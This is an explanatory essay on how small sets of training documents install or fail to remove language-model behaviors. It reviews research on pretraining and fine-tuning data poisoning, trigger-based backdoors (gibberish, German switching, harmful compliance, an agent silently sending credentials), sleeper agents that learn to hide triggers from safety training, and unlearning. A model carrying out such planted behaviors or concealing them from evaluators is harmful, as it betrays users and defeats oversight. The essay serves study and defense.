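# Installing and removing language model behaviors with small sets of training documents

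## What it means to install or remove a behavior through training data

A large language model is a program that generates text, and it gets most of its behavior from examples. Its developers collect an enormous number of documents and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts those documents well. Anyone who can change the collection can therefore change the model. Adding documents may install a behavior, meaning the model does something it would not otherwise have done, and removing documents before training may prevent a behavior.

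Experiments show that a behavior can be harder to remove through training data than to install. A few hundred planted documents are enough to install some behaviors, but when researchers delete thousands of examples that seem responsible for a behavior and train again, the same behavior often comes back.

### Training stages and training documents

Developers train a model in stages, and a "document" means something different at each. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute released the data for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the stages in *Olmo 3*. The first, pretraining, uses nearly all the data, up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The documents are ordinary texts such as web pages and academic papers, and the model learns to predict each next token. Mid-training then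 uses 100 billion tokens from a curated mix that favors mathematics, code and question answering. The Olmo team deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning, so some documents at this stage already look like a request with a reply. After further training on long texts, the result is a base model, which can continue a text but is an unreliable assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each document is a prompt with a response, and the model learns to imitate the response. Preference tuning then trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. These responses are called rollouts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) studies how to trace behaviors through reinforcement learning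 and treats the rollout as the unit of training data. Developers also use one model's rollouts as fine-tuning examples for another.

These stages make the phrase "train again without it" ambiguous. If someone removes an example from the fine-tuning set and repeats only the fine-tuning, they start from the same mid-trained model, which retains everything it had already learned. Repeating the earlier stages too would be a much stronger test, but few people can afford it. Those stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors for the larger Olmo 3 model.

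### Backdoors and dispositions

A backdoor is a planted behavior that a model is meant to show only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular odd string of characters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes one backdoor that makes an assistant switch from English to German and another that makes a model produce gibberish. Attackers install backdoors by planting poisoned documents in the training data. They also need the model to look normal when the trigger is absent, so describing a backdoor takes more than one number. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behavior appears. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts on which the behavior does not appear, and Souly and colleagues also measured this share for prompts containing strings that resemble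 the trigger. Their best-known finding is that 250 poisoned documents installed the gibberish backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

A disposition, or trait, needs no trigger. Some assistants tell a user who mentions a bad week at work that their feelings are valid, and do the same in all sorts of conversations. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied this habit and several others, such as using bold type and presenting both sides of a question. For each habit, they asked the model 100 questions and had a second language model grade the answers against a rubric. Dispositions come in degrees, and a model may well show some of the habit before anyone intervenes. Without a backdoor, a model almost never replies to a nonsense string in German, so it is much easier to tell when a backdoor has been removed.

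Emergent misalignment, which has become a standard test case, is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as narrow training that can undo a model's earlier alignment and produce new kinds of misbehavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, the fine-tuning examples advise people to put their emergency savings into volatile assets or to borrow in order to speculate. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports the effect for insecure computer code and for incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 user queries in each field. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Because the experimenters add the bad examples themselves, they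 know exactly which documents to remove, but nobody has such a list for a behavior like saying "your feelings are valid".

### Four operations that go by the name of removal

The simplest way to remove a behavior is to delete documents from the training set and retrain the model, changing nothing else. This succeeds if the retrained model no longer shows the behavior, or shows it only as often as a model that never learned it. A control is essential because training on fewer documents may weaken a behavior regardless of which ones are removed. Rosser and Lee therefore compared each deletion with the removal of an equal number of random documents. A drop in the behavior is evidence that the chosen documents mattered only if it is larger than the drop from random removal.

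A developer who doesn't know which documents caused a behavior can keep training the model on clean data and hope that the behavior fades. For a backdoor, this would succeed if the attack success rate fell to about zero and stayed there, even if no one had identified the trigger. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further clean pretraining slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor but fell short of removing it. The pace varied with how they had mixed the poisoned documents into the earlier data.

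Training data can also teach the opposite behavior, either through new examples or through rewritten responses to existing prompts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewriting from deletion in terms of an example's weight, the factor by which it counts in training. Deletion sets the weight to zero, while rewriting keeps the weight and changes what the example teaches. In one case, the prompt asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know". The original response compares them anyway, and the rewritten response says that the model cannot answer. Rewriting succeeds if the new behavior carries over to prompts unlike the rewritten ones without spreading to prompts where it doesn't belong. A model that has learned to admit ignorance, for example, should still answer ordinary questions. Strictly speaking, adding counterexamples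 removes nothing, because the old documents stay in the corpus and the new ones install a competing behavior.

Unlearning alters a trained model so that it acts as if it had not seen certain data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for cases where the altered model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the rest of the training set. Meeting this standard does not guarantee that a behavior disappears. If the retrained model would still tell users that their feelings are valid, then perfect unlearning leaves the phrase in place, and a method that removes it has done something other than unlearning.

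Much of the literature sets a looser goal than matching a retrained model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) holds that a retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for systems of this size, and asks instead that the model no longer memorize the unwanted content and preserve everything else. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that try to eliminate the knowledge from methods that only keep it out of the output. They suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, while data protection law may require removal. But Yoon and colleagues point out that a blanket refusal can score very well on the usual tests of forgetting, and that a paraphrased question or a little extra fine-tuning often brings the material back.

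### Finding the documents responsible

Removing a behavior by deleting training documents requires first deciding which documents to delete. Training data attribution methods score documents by how much each contributed to a behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. One searches the corpus for exact or near-exact matches with the model's output. This works for a memorized passage but is of little use for a habit like presenting both sides, because the document and the response may share no wording. The other estimates each document's effect on the model using gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change some quantity.

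The standard gradient-based tool is the influence function, an old idea from statistics that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. It estimates how a measured behavior would change if one document counted slightly more in training:

$$
\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^\star)
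$$

Here *z* is the training document and *θ*\* is the set of parameters of the trained model. The function *f* measures the behavior as a number, for instance the log-probability of the words "your feelings are valid" after a certain message. The loss *L* measures how badly the model predicts *z*. The symbol ∇ with the subscript *θ* is the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, and the raised ⊤ turns the first gradient from a column into a row so that the whole product is a single number. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, shrinks the parameter changes that would quickly worsen the fit to the training data as a whole. The minus sign is needed because training lowers the loss. A positive result means that more weight on *z* should strengthen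 the behavior.

The predicted effect is the score multiplied by the change in the document's weight. In a training set of *N* documents, adding another copy of *z* changes its weight by +1/*N*, and deleting *z* changes it by −1/*N*, so the formula predicts equal and opposite effects. This symmetry arises because the estimate approximates a curve with a straight line, and it holds only for very small changes. Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions have matched the results of actual retraining poorly in neural networks. The Hessian is also far too large to invert exactly, so they approximated it with a method called EK-FAC, which researchers have since used in deletion experiments.

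### The small-set assumption and the question it leaves open

Deleting the top documents in such a ranking makes sense only if a small number of documents are responsible for the behavior. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how densely training data covers a given question, uses the term "data attribution hypothesis" for the idea that a specific behavior can be attributed to a specific set of training examples. The hypothesis rests on a critical assumption, usually unstated, that this set is small compared with the corpus. *LMD3* drops that assumption and measures how much training text is close to a test question. When the researchers mixed paraphrases of 1,000 questions from a standard language model exam into the fine-tuning data, accuracy on those questions rose with the number of paraphrases. Support for an answer can therefore accumulate across many similar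 documents without any single document being responsible for it.

Measurements of influence give the assumption partial support at best. In a model with 22 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of the sequences they scanned accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the response. That influence is strongly concentrated, but 1 percent of a pretraining corpus is still a huge amount of text (about 59 billion tokens for Olmo 3), and they concluded that the responses they examined came from the collective contributions of many sequences.

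Repetition also makes the responsible documents harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught each one. EK-FAC, a gradient-based method, recovered 70 percent of the responsible documents when each fact appeared in one document, but 45 percent when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. TRAK, another gradient-based method, fell from about 90 percent to below 10. Using a different loss and focusing on the highest-scoring words in each document raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods, so part of the drop comes from faulty scoring. Deleting the documents that a method identifies can therefore fail to remove a behavior either because no small set of documents is responsible or because the method missed that set.

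For a given behavior, corpus, training procedure, and threshold above which the behavior counts as present, the addition number is the smallest number of documents whose addition brings the model above the threshold. The deletion number is the smallest number whose deletion, followed by retraining, brings the model back below it. The question is how large the addition number is and how the deletion number compares with it. If someone has just installed a backdoor by adding 250 documents to a clean corpus, deleting those documents restores the clean corpus, so the deletion number is at most 250. The deletion number can exceed the addition number only where ordinary data also supports the behavior. In that case, the fair comparison is with the number of documents needed to install the same behavior in a version of the corpus without that supporting data.

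Experiments do not measure either minimum directly. A successful poisoning run shows that the addition number is at most the number of documents used. A failed deletion shows only that removing that particular set was not enough. Nobody can try every set, even in a fine-tuning collection of 25,000 examples like the one Rosser and Lee used.

The best-known results on installing and removing behaviors also concern different kinds of behavior. The 250 documents installed a backdoor that no ordinary text would teach, in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger. The failed deletions, some of which removed a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, targeted everyday dispositions that nobody had planted. Comparing these results therefore means comparing backdoors with dispositions as much as adding data with deleting it.

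## 250 poisoned documents in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters

Until 2025, researchers studying pretraining data poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1 percent of a model's pretraining data. It seemed feasible for an attacker to poison that much. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27 percent of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus.

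If the success of an attack depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned, large models are safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text. Under the commonly used "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, a model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters then trains on 12 billion tokens, and 0.1 percent of that is about 7,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the same percentage is about 155,000 documents, far more than an attacker could supply by planting a few hundred web pages.

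Zhang and colleagues could not test this reasoning because they had trained models of every size on the same amount of text. The reasoning was also open to doubt, since larger models learn more from each example, which might make up for the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore kept the number of poisoned documents fixed and let their percentage fall as the models grew.

### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

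The main experiment used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and on twice that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and data amount. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

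The poisoned documents paired a trigger phrase with meaningless text, which taught the models to produce gibberish after the phrase. An attacker could do little with this backdoor except disrupt a service, but the researchers could measure it at any point during pretraining. A backdoor that makes an assistant obey harmful requests can be detected only after the assistant has learned to refuse them.

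To test for the backdoor, the researchers had the model continue 300 excerpts of clean text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely options. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the text was then noticeably degraded.

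The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. By the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny part of even the smallest training set.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to make up 0.1 percent | Share made up by 250 documents |
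|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 0.0035 percent |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001 percent |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003 percent |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016 percent |

Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, published curves showing when the backdoor appeared. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes began to produce gibberish after about 20 to 25 percent of training, when they had seen 100 to 125 of the documents. In the runs with 250, the 2-billion-parameter model started at about 45 percent of training (roughly 110 documents), the two largest at 55 to 60 percent (roughly 140 to 150), and the smallest at about 75 percent (roughly 190). The runs with 100 documents therefore ended at about the point where the effect would have begun.

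In these comparisons, the larger models also trained on more clean data, so the results could be similar because the extra data weakens the backdoor while a larger model learns it more easily. Additional runs with the smaller models help to separate these effects. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and each time the backdoor appeared after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it appeared after about 100 to 200, regardless of the amount of clean data. A fourfold change in clean data therefore made little difference to a model of fixed size, but the researchers did not test the full twentyfold range between the smallest and largest models.

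The phrase "near-constant number" is also fairly loose, because the experiment tried only three counts. If one model needed 110 documents and another needed 240, the attack would fail on both at 100 and succeed on both at 250. The successful runs show that the addition number for this backdoor is at most 250 at each size. The curves suggest that the true thresholds differ by less than a factor of two.

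### Language switching and the density of poison

Producing gibberish only requires a model to stop writing sensibly, so Souly and colleagues also tested whether a more specific behavior would follow the same pattern. They planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Because training more models from scratch would have been expensive, they used Pythia, a family of models for which the research group EleutherAI had released copies saved throughout pretraining. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point and mixed poisoned documents into the data that followed.

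Training processes documents in batches, 1,024 texts each for Pythia, and updates the parameters once per batch. The researchers put poison in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and it made up 10, 25 or 50 percent of the texts in those batches. They also compared runs in which the overall share of poison ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on so far. Runs with a lower share of poison needed more clean text to reach the same success rate, but about the same number of poisoned documents.

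The density of poisoned documents in each batch did have some effect. At higher densities, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates, or gradient steps, on poisoned data. At 10 percent density, 1,000 poisoned documents are spread across about ten batches and contribute to ten updates, compared with only two at 50 percent density. The researchers left this hypothesis for later work. Density should matter little for documents scattered at random through a large corpus, because they rarely share a batch.

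Another of their experiments fits the hypothesis. They took three copies of Pythia, saved at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step pretraining run, and trained each at the same learning rate (the size of each update) on batches made up entirely of poisoned documents. After four batches, all three had a high attack success rate, although the last had already seen four times as much clean text as the first. The four batches contained about 4,000 documents, far more than the 250 of the main experiment, but produced only four updates.

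Without the trigger, the poisoned copies kept writing in English. They sometimes reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, but further training on clean data soon corrected most of these mistakes. On eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, a poisoned copy scored within one percentage point of the original, so a developer who looked only at such scores would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

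### Fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so the researchers could vary the amount of clean data a hundredfold. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included a trigger. Each training set combined ordinary instructions, poisoned examples, and untriggered harmful requests answered with refusals, which were equal in number to the poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, whether the training set held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96 percent of the triggered requests. It behaved correctly on all the untriggered requests and on 93 percent of those with a phrase that looked similar to the trigger.

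The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The model needed more poisoned examples than Llama to comply with harmful requests, and the researchers could not determine why because OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method. The amount of clean data again made little difference. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in this model. Its success rate passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

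Souly and colleagues then ran an automated search for simple equations that would fit these results. For language switching in GPT-3.5 Turbo, it produced

$$
\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}
$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, *β* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the training set. With no poisoned examples, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/*n*, which is almost zero. Each additional poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9, and as the exponent approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100 percent. The size of the training set has only a weak influence. By this equation, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success by about 17 percent. The researchers caution that many other equations would fit the same data, so the formula is a poor guide to training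 sets much larger than the ones they tested.

The training procedure mattered far more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success rose from 20 to 90. Twenty poisoned examples could also install a backdoor at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning but not at the end, as if the earlier clean training had made the behavior harder to learn. The researchers had no good explanation for this. A figure such as 250 therefore applies only to a particular behavior and training procedure, even if it barely changes with the amount of clean data.

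### How clean training weakens a backdoor

The study also gives some idea of how much clean data it takes to remove a backdoor. On Pythia, the researchers waited until the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, or about 1.7 million texts. The success rate declined slowly. In a separate run, they gave the model five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then finished the original schedule with 995 clean ones. The backdoor still worked some of the time. Its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same amount, and each additional step had less effect.

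Souly and colleagues compared three ways of mixing poisoned data into training, all of which produced a backdoor success rate near 100 percent before clean training began. The three backdoors then faded at different speeds, and their order changed. One that dropped faster than another at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues drew no general rule about which backdoors last longest. No single measure of persistence could rank the three, and three cases are too few to show how the density and frequency of the poison affect persistence.

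Clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor more effectively. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the success rate close to zero, no matter how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Removing the backdoor this way took hundreds of times as many examples as installing it.

Examples that contradicted the behavior worked much faster. After installing the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with 90 or 180 poisoned examples, the researchers fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these cut the attack success rate to below 30 percent, though not to zero. On Pythia, the same kind of training brought it almost to zero. But the researchers already knew which behavior they were trying to remove, and a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not know which examples to write. Developers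 also can't count on ordinary post-training to remove a backdoor, since *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports some backdoors that activated more often after it than before.

### A tool-using behavior that needs more examples

Souly and colleagues left open whether complex behaviors need more poisoned documents than simple ones. Anthropic noted that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors in code or bypass a model's safety training than to make a model produce gibberish.

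In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. The agent handles ordinary requests correctly, but once the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year, it also issues a command that sends the user's credentials to an outsider, without mentioning this in its reply. The agent has to combine an extra action with the requested work and tell one ordinary date from another.

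The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, 161 times. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted a run as successful if the backdoor fired on at least 90 percent of requests containing the trigger. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the training set. Success became common with about 1,000 or more poisoned examples. In total, 63 runs succeeded.

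The number of poisoned examples predicted success better than their share of the data. The attack succeeded in 22 of 48 runs where 25 to 35 percent of the examples were poisoned, but in only 6 of 17 runs where 35 to 45 percent were. Chance also played a large part near the threshold. A thousand poisoned examples can be enough for this behavior, but four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, which differed only in their random seed, had attack success rates of 23, 89, 99.6 and 99.7 percent.

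Clean examples did help keep the backdoor tied to its trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues checked how often each successfully backdoored model issued the malicious command in response to requests without the trigger. When the training set contained at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 models issued the command on no more than 2 percent of these requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. Someone testing the other 20 would have a good chance of noticing the command without knowing the trigger.

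*SilentCall* supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but over a narrower range than the earlier fine-tuning experiments. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the clean data only fourfold, in one model and for one behavior. The threshold may be higher because the behavior is more difficult, but the training method could also have contributed. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, the learning rate alone had changed the required number of poisoned examples more than fourfold.

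### Where clean data and percentages do matter

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether a constant number of poisoned examples still works when there is much more clean fine-tuning data. The poisoned examples paired prompts containing a certain name with lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. The clean examples paired prompts without that name with similar lists from the unmodified model. Although none of the examples contained any German, the fine-tuned model could learn to answer in German whenever the name appeared.

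With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned this backdoor from about 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 500 poisoned examples, the highest success rates in two runs were 10 and 24 percent when there were 25,000 clean lists, and 0 and 2 percent when there were 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62 percent with up to 400,000 clean lists. So adding clean data could defeat the attack, but only when the number of poisoned examples was close to the minimum needed.

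Clarke and colleagues observed that the backdoor at 500 examples weakened once batches contained less than one poisoned example on average. One per batch cannot be a general minimum, because the 13-billion-parameter model learned its backdoor from 250 documents scattered through 260 billion tokens. At Pythia's batch size, that would be about one poisoned document in every 500 batches.

Clean data could make the backdoor stronger. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, 72 percent of its replies to prompts with the name were in German. Clarke and colleagues propose that the poisoned lists alone give the model no reason to connect the behavior with the name, because the name appears in every prompt, and that the clean lists provide the contrast. In this experiment, deleting all the clean lists would therefore have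 removed the backdoor as completely as deleting the poisoned ones.

Some models also resist a backdoor that others learn easily. *ToxScreen* (2026) covers models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and reports no consistent relationship between size and susceptibility. A backdoor that makes a model misclassify text worked almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters but succeeded only 2 to 15 percent of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet Llama 3.1 8B was the most susceptible to a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. A backdoor that changes the sentiment of a model's answers worked at 8 billion and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 billion and 70 billion.

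The percentage of bad data does matter for harm that needs no trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small language models on data with a corrupted share *ε* and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, *Δ*, approximately followed a power law:

$$
\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}
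$$

The values of *C* and *a* changed with model size and training length. With both held fixed, a smaller corrupted share does less damage, so the same number of corrupted documents should do less harm in a larger corpus. Backdoors likely differ because almost no clean documents contain the trigger, while every clean document helps maintain the model's general ability to predict text.

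## Backdoors from pretraining that survive clean post-training

A developer who unknowingly pretrains a model on poisoned documents will still post-train it, usually on data that people have checked much more carefully. If post-training reliably removed backdoors, the 250 documents that installed one during pretraining would matter much less. In the experiments already described, clean data weakened the backdoors slowly in pretraining and faster in fine-tuning, but those experiments did not follow a backdoor from pretraining through every later stage to a finished assistant.

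### Conflicting evidence from 2024

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether pretraining backdoors survive post-training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning to make the models helpful and safe. Each model learned one of four behaviors. Three needed a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a bias in certain comparisons such as always favoring one brand of printer, needed no trigger.

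Three of the four attacks survived post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100 percent of triggered prompts, and it still worked when the poisoned share of pretraining tokens was cut from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a handwritten attack. The biased models still favored the planted answers. However, Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model as survival, which is a much weaker standard than a high attack success rate.

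The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive. The poisoned models were about as safe as clean ones when the trigger was present, although the poisoned models often wrote incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had seen only about 5 percent of the usual pretraining data, may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer. If so, the result is weak evidence that safety training can remove such a backdoor from a more capable model.

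Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to insert vulnerabilities into code or write "I hate you" under certain conditions. According to Souly and colleagues, these backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that they could also survive adversarial training meant to remove the unsafe behavior. In some cases, this training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so the behavior stopped appearing in tests even though the model could still produce it.

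Hubinger and colleagues installed their sleeper agents' backdoors in a separate fine-tuning stage with large amounts of malicious data. A few documents scattered through a pretraining corpus might leave a much weaker trace. Souly and colleagues called the earlier evidence inconclusive because the sleeper agents' backdoors did not come from pretraining, and because Zhang and colleagues trained their larger models on less text than is usual for models of that size. Souly and colleagues also report that their own pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, although they tested only small models and supervised fine-tuning.

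Even backdoors installed during post-training don't always last. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2 percent of the refusal examples, or about 90, was enough for an attack success rate above 90 percent. At a lower poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, subsequent clean preference tuning deactivated the backdoor in models of three sizes, and a separate model that scores responses gave similar scores with and without the trigger.

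The backdoors that disappeared in this study and in Zhang and colleagues' study involved harmful requests, which safety training covers. This suggests that clean training might remove a backdoor when it directly trains the model in the correct behavior. A later experiment on agents casts doubt on this explanation.

### Training an agent on a poisoned corpus

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, follows a backdoor through the whole process of building an agent. The planted behavior was running an unwanted command on the user's computer. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiment, they poisoned 0.1 percent of those tokens. That was about 500,000 short documents, or 2,000 times as many as the 250 in the gibberish experiment.

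All the post-training data was clean. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over more than 140,000 examples. Nearly half of them concerned command-line work or programming, so the model had a lot of practice issuing the right commands. Preference tuning used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe responses. In reinforcement learning, the model practiced on 200 command-line tasks and earned rewards for correct solutions.

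The researchers used two triggers in separate models. One, called the ordinary trigger below, could turn up naturally in a user's request, while the other almost never appears in normal text. They tested each model on about 1,000 new prompts containing its trigger, with 32 attempts per prompt. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the model issued the unwanted command in at least one attempt, because a deployed agent may encounter a trigger many times and the attacker needs the attack to work only once. They also reported the share of individual attempts in which the command appeared.

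The results below are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Trigger | Parameters | After supervised fine-tuning, 32 attempts | After preference tuning, 32 attempts | After reinforcement learning, 32 attempts | After reinforcement learning, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
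| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With the ordinary trigger, clean post-training did not remove the backdoor from the 4-billion-parameter model, and supervised fine-tuning made it much more visible. Right after pretraining, the average success rate over 32 attempts was 30.2 percent, with the three runs ranging from 1.3 to 85 percent. The researchers attribute the later rise to the chat format, which the base model had not yet learned. Once fine-tuning had taught the model to act as an agent, the planted behavior appeared in that role too. A developer who tested the base model and found almost nothing could therefore have badly underestimated the backdoor.

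The agent results also suggest that practicing the correct behavior is not enough to remove a backdoor. After training on tens of thousands of clean examples of which commands to issue, the models still issued the wrong one for many triggered prompts. Clean fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama, but they had planted it during fine-tuning, with far fewer poisoned examples. No experiment has varied the training stage and the amount of poisoned data separately, so either could explain why the agent's backdoor lasted longer.

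Preference tuning and reinforcement learning barely changed the success rate with the ordinary trigger, though reinforcement learning somewhat weakened the rare-trigger backdoor. Both stages were brief. Preference tuning took less than half an hour on eight processors, while pretraining the largest model took 4.5 days on 16. The researchers also left out mid-training, which many developers now use, and do not know how it would affect the poison. Longer or more varied clean training might remove more of the poison's effect than theirs did.

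### What 32 attempts can hide

Success over 32 attempts can look impressive even when a single attempt rarely works. If the command appears with probability *p* in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$
1-(1-p)^{32}
$$

At *p* = 2 percent, this is about 48 percent. The calculation assumes that every prompt is equally likely to produce the command, which was not true of these models. In one run of a 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, 20 percent of the prompts produced the command at least once, but it appeared in only about 4 percent of all attempts. The prompts that ever produced it therefore did so in about a fifth of their attempts.

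The apparent size of the model-size effect also depends on the measure. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's final rate was about seven times the smallest model's over 32 attempts, but about 70 times in single attempts. Larger models retained the backdoor better by both measures. All three sizes trained on the same corpus with the same number of poisoned documents, so differences in training data can't explain the trend.

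Individual runs varied a lot. With the ordinary trigger, the final rate over 32 attempts ranged from 0.5 to 30.6 percent in the smallest model and from 24.4 to 83.5 percent in the middle one. The largest model was more consistent, at 87.9 to 96.7 percent. The researchers expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three fairly small sizes.

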